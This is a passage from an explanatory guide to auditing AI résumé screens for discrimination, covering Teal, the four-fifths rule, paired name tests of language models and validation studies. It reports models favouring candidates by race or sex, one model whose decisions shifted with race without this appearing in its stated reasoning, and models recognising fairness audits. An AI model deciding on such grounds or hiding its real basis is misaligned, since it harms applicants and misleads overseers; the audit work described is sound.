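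The Supreme Court answered no in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked for almost two years as provisional supervisors. They had to pass a written exam to keep the post, and they failed. Of the Black candidates, 26 of 48 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 White candidates (80%). The ratio of the pass rates is 0.68, and z for the difference is about 3.8. The state had apparently already set the pass mark at 65 to reduce the gap, because Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower on average.

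Teal and her colleagues sued. About a month before trial, the state promoted 46 people from those who had passed. It promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 White ones (14%). The state argued that this "bottom line" defeated the claim. The Court disagreed, five to four. The statute forbids an employer to classify applicants in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities, and the majority read this as protecting each person rather than the group. Promoting other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed a test that the state had not shown to be related to the job.

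*Teal* rejected the bottom-line defence, which most federal courts that had considered it had accepted, according to Lasker (1990) in *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense*. The Uniform Guidelines include a version of this defence. Under section 4C, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), the agencies will usually not expect an employer to evaluate or validate individual steps if the whole process has no adverse impact. But this clause covers only the agencies' own discretion, and an applicant's lawsuit does not depend on it. Law360 reported that the EEOC's proposal to rescind the Guidelines had gone to the White House for review. If the Guidelines are rescinded, *Teal* will remain, because the Court was interpreting the statute.

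Under *Teal*, the 195 Black nurses whom the screen rejected can challenge it even though the hospital hired at equal rates. The auditor should therefore test the screen on its own. She should also test the whole process, because small gaps multiply across steps. If the screen and the interview each have a ratio of 0.85, both satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the final ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which does not.

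### When a recruiter sees the score

Nobody who failed the exam in *Teal* could go on, but many employers describe their screens differently. In one survey, 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). In the Resume.org survey of US workers, however, only 26% of companies required a person to oversee every rejection. When a recruiter sees the score and then decides, it is not obvious whose decisions the auditor should count.

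She could count only the recruiter's decisions, on the view that the software merely advises. That would be reasonable if recruiters formed their own opinions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do. The researchers paid 575 US adults on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to act as recruiters, and 528 of them gave usable data. Each participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and let the researchers discard answers from inattentive participants.

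Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favor one race. The four qualified résumés were about equally good. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers picked the closest matches using ratings from 40 other people. Names and memberships, such as an office in a Black student union, indicated race. The 16 occupations included eight high-status ones, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper.

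Participants did the task once without advice and three times with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had generated the advice themselves, at levels of bias they chose. For the moderate level, they had three real language models rank résumés by similarity to the job description, and copied how often White candidates ranked higher. They also ran a reversed version. At the severe level, the advice recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status jobs, or the reverse. The table shows how often the advice favored White candidates and how often participants did, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

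| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, following stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe, reversed | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

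Participants showed no significant preference without advice or with neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from it. They resisted only when the bias was total, and then only a little. The often-repeated figure of 90% comes from that severe condition in high-status jobs. For realistic levels of bias, the better figure is 75%, compared with 49% without advice.

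Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor followed them to some extent. Participants with hiring experience followed them no less than the others, though few had much experience. One possible remedy is a test of unconscious associations between race and status, which some participants took before choosing candidates. It seemed to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

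The experiment probably overstates how readily recruiters follow recommendations, because the candidates were nearly tied. Participants also faced no consequences for following the advice, whereas a recruiter who passes over a clearly better candidate may have to work with the person she picked. The researchers discarded about a third of the trials, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because an early error had produced the wrong mix of recommendations. Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm helped employers find better or less conventional applicants, and another in which people advised by algorithms discriminated more than people deciding alone.

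Still, an employer cannot assume that a recruiter will correct a biased screen. Suppose the hospital's recruiter passes 90% of the applicants the model recommends and 10% of those it does not, whatever their race. If the model recommends 50% of White and 35% of Black applicants, the recruiter passes 50% of White and 38% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rises only from 0.70 to 0.76. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which draws on the same experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve this problem.

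The auditor should count both the model's recommendations and the recruiter's choices. This requires a log of what the recruiter saw, whether the recruiter opened the file and what happened next. From the log, the auditor can calculate the impact ratio for each set of decisions and how often the recruiter overruled the model for each group. If the recruiter almost never overrules the model, the recommendation is in practice the decision, whatever the employer's policy calls it. If the recruiter reverses the model's rejections more often for White applicants than for Black applicants, those overrides introduce a separate disparity.

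### Applicants whose race nobody recorded

An auditor can't calculate a ratio without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Under the Guidelines, employers are expected to record race, sex and ethnicity, with safeguards against misuse. Employers usually ask applicants to fill in a voluntary form, which many decline to do, and keep the answers from the people or software scoring the résumés. In the pymetrics data, 59.8% of applicants have no race on record, partly because each employer could choose whether to let pymetrics ask.

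Bommasani and colleagues did not try to fill in missing answers about race. They expect their figures to understate adverse impact, since they could not count affected applicants who gave no race and could not test positions where too few applicants gave one. That is true of the number of people and positions affected, but the 10.6% rate could be too high or too low because it depends on who chose to answer.

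Missing race data can distort the hospital's ratio. Suppose half its White applicants report their race, and 50% of those pass. Only 120 of its 300 Black applicants report theirs, and because they happen to be the better-qualified ones, 54 of them pass, or 45%. The auditor calculates a ratio of 0.90. But only 51 of the 180 Black applicants who leave the form blank pass, or 28%, so the true ratio is still 0.70. If the better-qualified Black applicants had left it blank instead, perhaps because they feared discrimination, the gap would have looked larger than it was.

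When few candidates leave out their race, the auditor can calculate how much the missing answers could change the ratio of Black to White pass rates. In *Teal*, 15 of the 329 candidates did not identify their race, and nine of them passed. If all nine were Black and the six who failed were White, the ratio would rise from 0.68 to 0.79. If the nine were White and the six were Black, it would fall to 0.60. The exam fails the four-fifths rule either way. With 60% of answers missing, the range would be too wide to be useful.

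The alternative is to infer race from names and addresses. A common method starts with the racial mix of people who share an applicant's surname and adjusts it for where she lives. Suppose 40% of people with her surname are Black and 60% are White, and her neighborhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 White Americans. The auditor multiplies 40 by 3 and 60 by 1, which gives 120 to 60, or a two-thirds chance that she is Black. The method assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

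Surnames are often weak evidence of race. Wilson and colleagues chose names that people strongly associate with one race, yet the surnames Johnson and Williams appear on both their Black and White lists. They added memberships to the résumés partly for this reason. Addresses help most where neighborhoods are segregated, and an applicant who gives only an email address and a city provides little evidence.

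Errors in inferred race tend to hide gaps in pass rates. Suppose the method mislabels 20% of the hospital's applicants in each group, at random. The 340 people it labels Black include 100 White applicants, and 39% of the 340 pass. The 460 people it labels White include 60 Black applicants, and 48% of the 460 pass. The measured ratio is 0.82, so a screen with a true ratio of 0.70 appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

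The errors may not be random, though. The method is most likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly White neighborhoods. If they also have stronger résumés than other Black applicants, removing them from the Black group makes the gap look larger. An auditor who has self-reported race for some applicants can compare it with the inferred race to get an error rate for each group, though only for people willing to answer.

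Nobody can calculate a selection rate from the federal government's workforce data, because the data count employees and not applicants. Since 1966, employers with at least 100 employees have had to report each year how many men and women, and how many people of each race, work in ten broad job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The agency argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing discrimination law and that collecting them is a substantial burden.

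## Changing only the name: paired tests of language models

The auditor in a paired name test assigns the names, so she does not need to know any applicant's race. The two versions of each résumé differ only in the name, so if one group of names consistently does better, the names caused the difference.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

The auditor first needs a long list of names for each group, because with only two or three she could mistake a quirk of one name for an effect of race. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), an early test of GPT-3.5, used four names for each combination of race and sex. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 40 first names for each, from lists that draw on US voter and mortgage records. She then changes only the name, keeping the rest of the résumé, the job, the prompt, the model version and the cutoff the same. She submits the two versions of each résumé in separate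 requests, so that the model cannot compare them, and records which ones pass.

Suppose she does this with 1,000 résumés and gets these results:

| | Black name passes | Black name fails |
|---|---|---|
| White name passes | 520 pairs | 50 pairs |
| White name fails | 30 pairs | 400 pairs |

The White names pass 570 times (57%) and the Black names 550 times (55%), a gap of two percentage points. In 920 pairs the name made no difference, so the evidence lies in the other 80, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If the screen ignored names and its answers merely varied at random, a discordant pair would be as likely to favor one name as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

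χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White name passes, and c is the number in which only the Black name passes. Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. With b = 50 and c = 30, χ² is 19²/80, or about 4.5. Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant.

The z-test for two selection rates would have missed this gap. It treats the 2,000 submissions as 2,000 separate applicants and gives a z of only 0.9, because it counts variation in résumé quality as noise. In a paired test that variation cancels, because each résumé is submitted under both names. The impact ratio is 55/57, or 0.96, so it would not flag the gap either. A small effect can still matter legally, because the paired test is a test for disparate treatment, and passing the four-fifths rule is not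 a defense to that.

A language model may also give different answers to the same request. Researchers usually set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this does not guarantee identical answers. The auditor can check by submitting some résumés twice under the same name. If 8% of those pairs also disagree, then the 80 discordant pairs in the example are no more than the screen's usual inconsistency would produce, but the lopsided split between them would still need explaining.

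### Field experiments on employers

Economists developed the method to test human recruiters. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They sent each employer different résumés, because an employer might notice the same one arriving twice, and assigned the names at random so that the two groups of résumés would be equally good on average. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% rate for Black-sounding names.

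Kline and his coauthors used the same approach for their 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. They generated schools and work histories to suit each location and assigned distinctively Black or White names. Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. The gap was 1.6 points when they compared applications for the same kind of job at the same employer. Men and women heard back at about the same rate on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women.

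An auditor can give a language model the identical résumé under both names, which no field experiment on employers can do. But almost all published tests use prompts written by researchers, whereas Kline and his coauthors measured how real companies responded to applications for real vacancies.

### The tests of 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar the texts are. The researchers compared 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description, then tested whether one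 group's names appeared among them more often than chance would explain.

The study included 27 such tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's in all 27.

The 85.1% is a share of tests and does not measure the size of the advantage. To estimate that, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. For one of the models, they took the 50 top-ranked résumés for each job and divided the lower of White and Black men's selection rates by the higher. The average ratio was 0.763, and the ratio fell below 0.8 in 55% of cases. But with only 50 places, chance alone produces low ratios. If the places went at random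 to two large groups of equal size, the average ratio would be 0.81, and 48% of cases would fall below 0.8. So the model favored White men consistently, but for any single job the effect of the names was hard to distinguish from chance.

The result also depended on which names the researchers picked. In the main experiment, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, roughly the ratio of the two populations' sizes. When Wilson and Caliskan chose White and Black names that were equally common, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

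Bloomberg's reporters tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on four jobs at Fortune 500 companies. For each job they generated eight nearly identical résumés, gave each a name from a different combination of race and sex, shuffled them and asked for a ranking. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, names distinctive to Asian women ranked first for a financial analyst job more than twice as often as names distinctive to Black men. No group did worst in every job; women's names, for example, did better for a human-resources role.

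In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner, whose company interviewing.io sells interview practice to software engineers, ran the significance test that Bloomberg had left out. An unbiased model would put each of the eight groups first in about 125 of 1,000 rankings, give or take about ten by chance. Lerner found that GPT-3.5's choices differed significantly from chance for the financial analyst and human-resources jobs but not for the software engineer or retail manager jobs. GPT-4's did not differ significantly for any of the four, though the human-resources job came close. Her table therefore contradicts her claim that the data contain no evidence of racial bias. She acknowledges that 10,000 rankings might have revealed differences that 1,000 did not.

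In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the real applications of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, pronouns and titles and replacing the college with one of three similar Texas universities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated every version from 1 to 5.

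The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. The gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. To check whether the model was responding to the district's diverse student body, they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia, and the results were similar.

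### What newer models do

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan asked language models for a yes or no on each candidate. They took about 6,000 entry-level postings from large US companies and made four pairs of candidates for each posting. This gave 24,024 pairs of Black and White names for each of fourteen models, and 48,048 pairs of male and female names for each of thirteen. The table shows the racial gaps for eight of the models.

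| Model | Gap in pass rates (percentage points) | Names favored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 2.12 | White |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0.61 | Black |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 3.01 | Black |
| Llama-3.3-70B (November 2024) | 0.16 | Neither, statistically |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 | Black |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 | Black |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | Black |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 0.14 | Neither, statistically |

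For GPT-3.5, only the White name passed in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 186. Of the other thirteen models, none significantly favored White names and nine significantly favored Black names, though two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, ten models favored women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

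Gaps of this size would violate the four-fifths rule only in a very selective screen. For example, a three-point gap between selection rates of 13% and 10% gives a ratio of 0.77.

The average gap can also hide how often a name changes the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences canceled out, leaving the net gap of three points. Some may have been random, because Gao, Jiang and Yan relied on a temperature of zero to make the answers repeatable, which does not guarantee that they are. But if the names caused the differences, one applicant in seven could get a different result with another name, for reasons not closely tied to race.

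In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) also found smaller effects in newer models. They took 400 pairings of a job with a résumé, made 80 versions of each and had twelve models score every version from 1 to 10. LLaMA-1, an early model from Meta, showed significant racial effects in around 80% of occupations. In GPT-4o and the later LLaMA models, the estimated effects of race and sex were zero. The names may still have had small effects on those models' scores, because the researchers used a form of regression that sets small effects to exactly zero.

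Vohra and Ravikiran tested the most recent models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. They put 40 names on each of twelve résumés, and did the same with credit applications and emergency-room cases, for 40,726 requests in all. The models rated each person from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, and ranked people in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models shortlisted 56% of the résumés, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

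Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by planting a gap of 0.50 in the emergency-room rankings, which they measured as 0.48. They could not reliably detect planted gaps of 0.10 or less. For hiring, they ran thousands more comparisons and ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about one-twentieth of a place in the ranking. But they used only twelve résumés and short prompts, so their results do not show how the same models would behave in a particular company's screen.

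### Why the results point in different directions

Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that training explains the reversal. A language model first learns from text, including any prejudice in it, and developers then adjust the model, partly using people's judgments of its answers. On this account, GPT-3.5 kept the preference for White names it had picked up from the text, developers overcorrected in later models, and the latest models are closer to neutral. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary by researchers of their own experiment on how models score résumés, offers a similar explanation. The models they tested gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones, so any overcorrection was uneven.

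There is little evidence for this explanation. The only 2023 model in the comparison is GPT-3.5, and a January 2024 version of it favored women and minority candidates in the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues. The update could explain the conflict, but so could the task, because the 2024 version received full applications and interview transcripts, while the 2023 version received a short profile and a job title.

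Results also depend on whether researchers ask a model to choose between candidates or rate each one. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. He repeated each comparison with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When he replaced the names with neutral labels such as "Candidate A", the gap disappeared. When he asked for a separate rating of each CV, women scored only negligibly higher. Choosing between two equal candidates can turn a tiny preference into a decision, because nothing else separates them.

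Salary estimates show the opposite preference. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate what each candidate should earn. Every model gave men higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In the recruiter role, GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions.

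That gap does not come from names alone, because the male versions also had adjectives such as "decisive" where the female versions had ones such as "empathetic". A test that changes both at once cannot isolate the effect of the names, so the researchers reran 300 résumés and varied the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and similar wording accounted for the rest.

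When candidates appear side by side, their order can matter as much as their names. Most of Rozado's models tended to choose whoever came first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring, lending and medical rankings, first-listed candidates gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex they measured, though the difference between the two effects was uncertain. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, reports a similar preference for the first candidate. An auditor who always lists the White name first would mistake this preference for racial bias. She should test every pair in both orders, and with the names swapped between the résumés.

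A more realistic prompt can also create a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models a simple screening prompt that warned against discrimination and found almost no difference between Black and White candidates. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 points. Women also passed more often than men, usually by a smaller margin.

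Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but the gap remained when they deleted it. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning did not help to find the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but neither appeared in its written reasoning.

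Tests outside the United States have also given inconsistent results. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with job ads from India in which most models recommended women for lower-paid work than equally qualified men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one Indian study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another that changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, sex or region.

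### Clubs, colleges, disability and age

A résumé can reveal who someone is even without a name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a college where most students are not Black (Georgetown or Emory). Models favored the candidates from the Black colleges. Iso and colleagues changed the college itself and found effects in some newer models that had shown none for names. In LLaMA-3.1, these effects appeared in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in the previous version, but the average effects were no more than about 0.035 points on a ten-point scale.

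A college may indicate a candidate's education as well as race, so these results are harder to interpret than those from changing only a name. The same is true of the awards from professional associations for Black or female members that Castleman and colleagues added to some résumés. A direct statement of race can also affect results when a name does not. In the Manhattan Institute's experiment, a very small difference between ethnic groups vanished once the researchers deleted the ethnicity field.

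In the best-known test of disability bias, Kate Glazko and colleagues added disability-related awards to a résumé and asked ChatGPT to rank it against others. Wilson and Caliskan report that the résumé with the awards came first only 25% of the time. An award should count in a candidate's favor, so a low ranking suggests that the mention of disability outweighed it. Keita and colleagues report that fairness instructions reduced the penalty.

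Age has received less attention. Gao, Jiang and Yan kept it the same within each pair. It is harder to vary than a name because the clues are graduation dates and career length, and experience may be relevant to the job. Changing a candidate's graduation date to 1990 without changing the ten years of work history creates a long unexplained gap, but filling that gap with more jobs makes the older candidate better qualified on paper.

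These omissions matter because human employers discriminate on the same grounds. Keita and colleagues cite a review of nearly all the field experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. The plaintiff in the lawsuit against Workday alleges both age and disability discrimination, and a test that changes only names would detect neither.

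### What else a name signals

A name may suggest that a person grew up poor, has little education or was born abroad. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate those associations from race. If a screen marks down "Lakisha" but would treat a Black applicant named Emily like anyone else, the lower score may reflect class rather than race.

The choice of names can make this worse. To represent Black candidates, Iso and colleagues used software that generates typical names for a given country and language, and the African options were Zulu and Twi. A recruiter or a model would probably assume that someone with a Zulu name is an immigrant from South Africa, so the test provides little evidence of how a model treats a Black American called Jamal. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing names from several social classes within each race and checking whether the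 gap persists.

A model may also miss the race or sex that a name is meant to signal. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each candidate's race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched what the researchers intended. In Keita and colleagues' check, four models identified Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab candidates almost every time, with the help of other details in the résumés, but identified White candidates only 8% of the time, usually answering that they could not tell. A test of Black and White names may therefore compare a candidate whose race the model registers with one whose race it does not. If the model registers neither candidate's race, the absence of a gap does not show how it would treat a candidate whose race was obvious.

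A name penalty would not make for a better screen if it reflected class rather than race, as an employer might argue. That would explain the mechanism, but a guess about someone's childhood from a first name is not a qualification, and the penalty would still fall mainly on Black applicants. The useful audit finding is that the name changed the decision, which the auditor can report without claiming to know which association was responsible.

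### From a prompt to an employer's screen

A name test holds qualifications equal, but real groups of applicants differ in their colleges, past employers and neighborhoods, so a name test can give a different result from a comparison of actual applicants. When Gaebler and colleagues changed only names and similar details on the Texas applications, GPT-3.5 slightly favored minority candidates. When they compared the 801 actual applicants, the result depended on the cutoff. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White ones to get a 5, White applicants were more likely to get at least a 4, and the groups were about equally likely to get at least a 3. The sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely.

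Employers often propose removing names before the model reads a résumé, which would guarantee a perfect score on a name test. But Gaebler and colleagues found that deleting names, pronouns and other obvious clues barely changed the gaps between real applicants, and that a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. They therefore describe the name test as usually a conservative measure of disparate impact.

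Defenders of the screens can point out that human recruiters are biased too, but Lerner's comparison of GPT with human employers does not show that GPT was less biased. She calculated that GPT put Black candidates first 1.5 percentage points less often than it would have by chance, compared with a 2.1-point gap for employers in Kline and his coauthors' field experiment. Each group had a 12.5% chance of coming first in Bloomberg's test of GPT, so GPT's gap was a relative drop of 12%. Employers responded to about a quarter of the applications in the field experiment, so their gap was a relative drop of about 9%. The defenders' argument is stronger for recent models, several of which show no measurable gap in simple tests.

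There is good evidence that the null result does not arise because models recognize an audit and adjust their answers, at least with the prompts Vohra and Ravikiran used. The researchers gave models four identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for. In 89% of cases the models described it as a test of fairness or bias, and they ranked all such candidates as equal. When the researchers hid the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, the models offered that explanation only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant racial gap.

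A slight preference for a name can decide the outcome for applicants close to a screen's cutoff, and in a pool of thousands there may be hundreds of them. Another defense, that real candidates are rarely identical and so such a preference would seldom decide anything, holds only for clearly strong or clearly weak applicants.

The experiments by Karvonen and Marks are the main reason not to rely on somebody else's test. The same model, given the same warning against discrimination, showed no gap with one prompt and a large gap with another. Even their realistic prompts usually left out a detailed job description, which most employers would include. An auditor should run the paired résumés through a copy of the employer's actual system, with the same parser, prompt, model version and cutoff, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes.

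She also needs to check that the screen can tell candidates apart, because one that gave every résumé the same score would never produce a discordant pair. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms with matched résumés and with résumés that did not fit the job. Several platforms that appeared relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

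## What counts as proof that a screen is related to the job

A screen that ignores names can still be bad at choosing nurses. Under section 3, the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) treat a screen with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, meaning shown that its scores are related to the job, or one of a few exceptions applies. The Guidelines don't require employers to validate a screen that has no adverse impact.

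A screen is valid only for a particular use of its scores in a particular job. Suppose the hospital's screen scores each résumé from 0 to 100. The scores might identify good intensive-care nurses but be useless for choosing billing clerks. Even for nurses, they might be accurate enough to turn away people without the basic qualifications but not precise enough to show that a nurse who scores 84 is better than one who scores 81. A vendor's claim that its screen is "validated" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor names the job and the use.

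Employers can turn to two professional documents as well as the Guidelines. Three associations of psychologists and educational researchers publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014. Jeanneret and Zedeck, in *Professional Guidelines Standards*, quote its aim of helping people assess "the validity of interpretations of test scores for the intended test uses". The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) applies the same ideas to hiring in its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). The Guidelines give the most detail on what an employer must document. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel calls that burden unlawful in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

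### Job analysis

A validity study normally starts with a job analysis, a systematic account of what people in the job do. At the hospital, an analyst might watch intensive-care nurses at work, interview them and their supervisors, and list the nurses' tasks, such as adjusting ventilators, recording drug doses and handing over patients at the end of a shift. Experienced nurses then rate how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake would do. The analyst works out what a nurse must already know on the first day to do the critical tasks.

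If a screen has an adverse impact, employers should generally not use it to select for skills that new hires would learn in a brief orientation. A screen that gives points for knowing the hospital's records software, which new nurses learn in two days, would conflict with this rule. A prompt that asks the model to rate an entry-level nurse's potential as a manager might also be a problem, because the EEOC and its partner agencies accept selection for a higher-level job only if most of the employees who stay will reach it within a reasonable time, seldom more than five years.

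A job posting is a poor substitute for a job analysis. Managers write postings to attract applicants, often by editing the last one, and a line such as "five years' experience required" may be there only out of habit. If the prompt contains only the posting, the model scores applicants against such requirements. If it contains only a job title, nobody at the hospital has decided what the score should measure.

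### Comparing scores with performance

Criterion-related validity is evidence that scores are statistically related to a measure of job performance, which psychologists call the criterion. The hospital would take the screen's scores for a group of nurses, collect a measure of how well each one later worked, and calculate the correlation between the two:

r = (1/n) Σ zₓ z_y

Here n is the number of nurses, zₓ is how many standard deviations a nurse's score lies above or below the average score, and z_y is the same for performance. If nurses with above-average scores also tend to perform above average, the products zₓz_y are mostly positive and r is positive. The value of r ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

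Correlations between hiring scores and job performance are modest. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.20, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen nurses is the better performer 56% of the time. That is a small improvement over chance for any one decision, but it adds up over thousands.

The EEOC's Guidelines generally call for a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of finding one, the hospital needs roughly this many nurses:

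n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the correlation. The arctanh function stretches r slightly so that its sampling error follows a bell curve. For r = 0.20, arctanh r is 0.203, and the study needs 194 hires. It needs about 780 for r = 0.10 and about 85 for r = 0.30.

Few hospitals hire 194 intensive-care nurses in a year or two. With 40 hires, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.20 less than one time in four, so a failure to find one would be weak evidence that none exists. The hospital can combine jobs that share substantially the same major duties, or run a joint study with other hospitals, which the agencies encourage. If a study still isn't feasible, the hospital should normally change the screen to remove the adverse impact or find some other lawful justification for it.

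At a very large employer, a score can have a statistically significant correlation with job performance and still predict it poorly. Among 10,000 hires, a correlation of 0.03 is significant, but of any two hires, the one with the higher score would be the better performer only 51% of the time. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but the agencies look closely at a procedure that combines a large sample, a low correlation and a large adverse impact. They also look closely when an employer relies on a single score that is related to only one of many job duties.

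The study needs a good measure of job performance. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, but two supervisors often rate the same person differently. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that their ratings correlate at about 0.60. A supervisor who has seen the screen's score may rate the nurse to match it, which would create a correlation even if the screen didn't predict performance, so the hospital has to keep the scores from the raters. Ratings can also reflect a supervisor's prejudice. If supervisors underrate Black nurses and the screen does too, the shared bias will make the screen look more valid than it is.

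Some measures involve less judgment. An employer may use output, error rates, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it can show that they matter in its workplace. These measures can still mislead. For example, a nurse may have a high error count because she takes the sickest patients.

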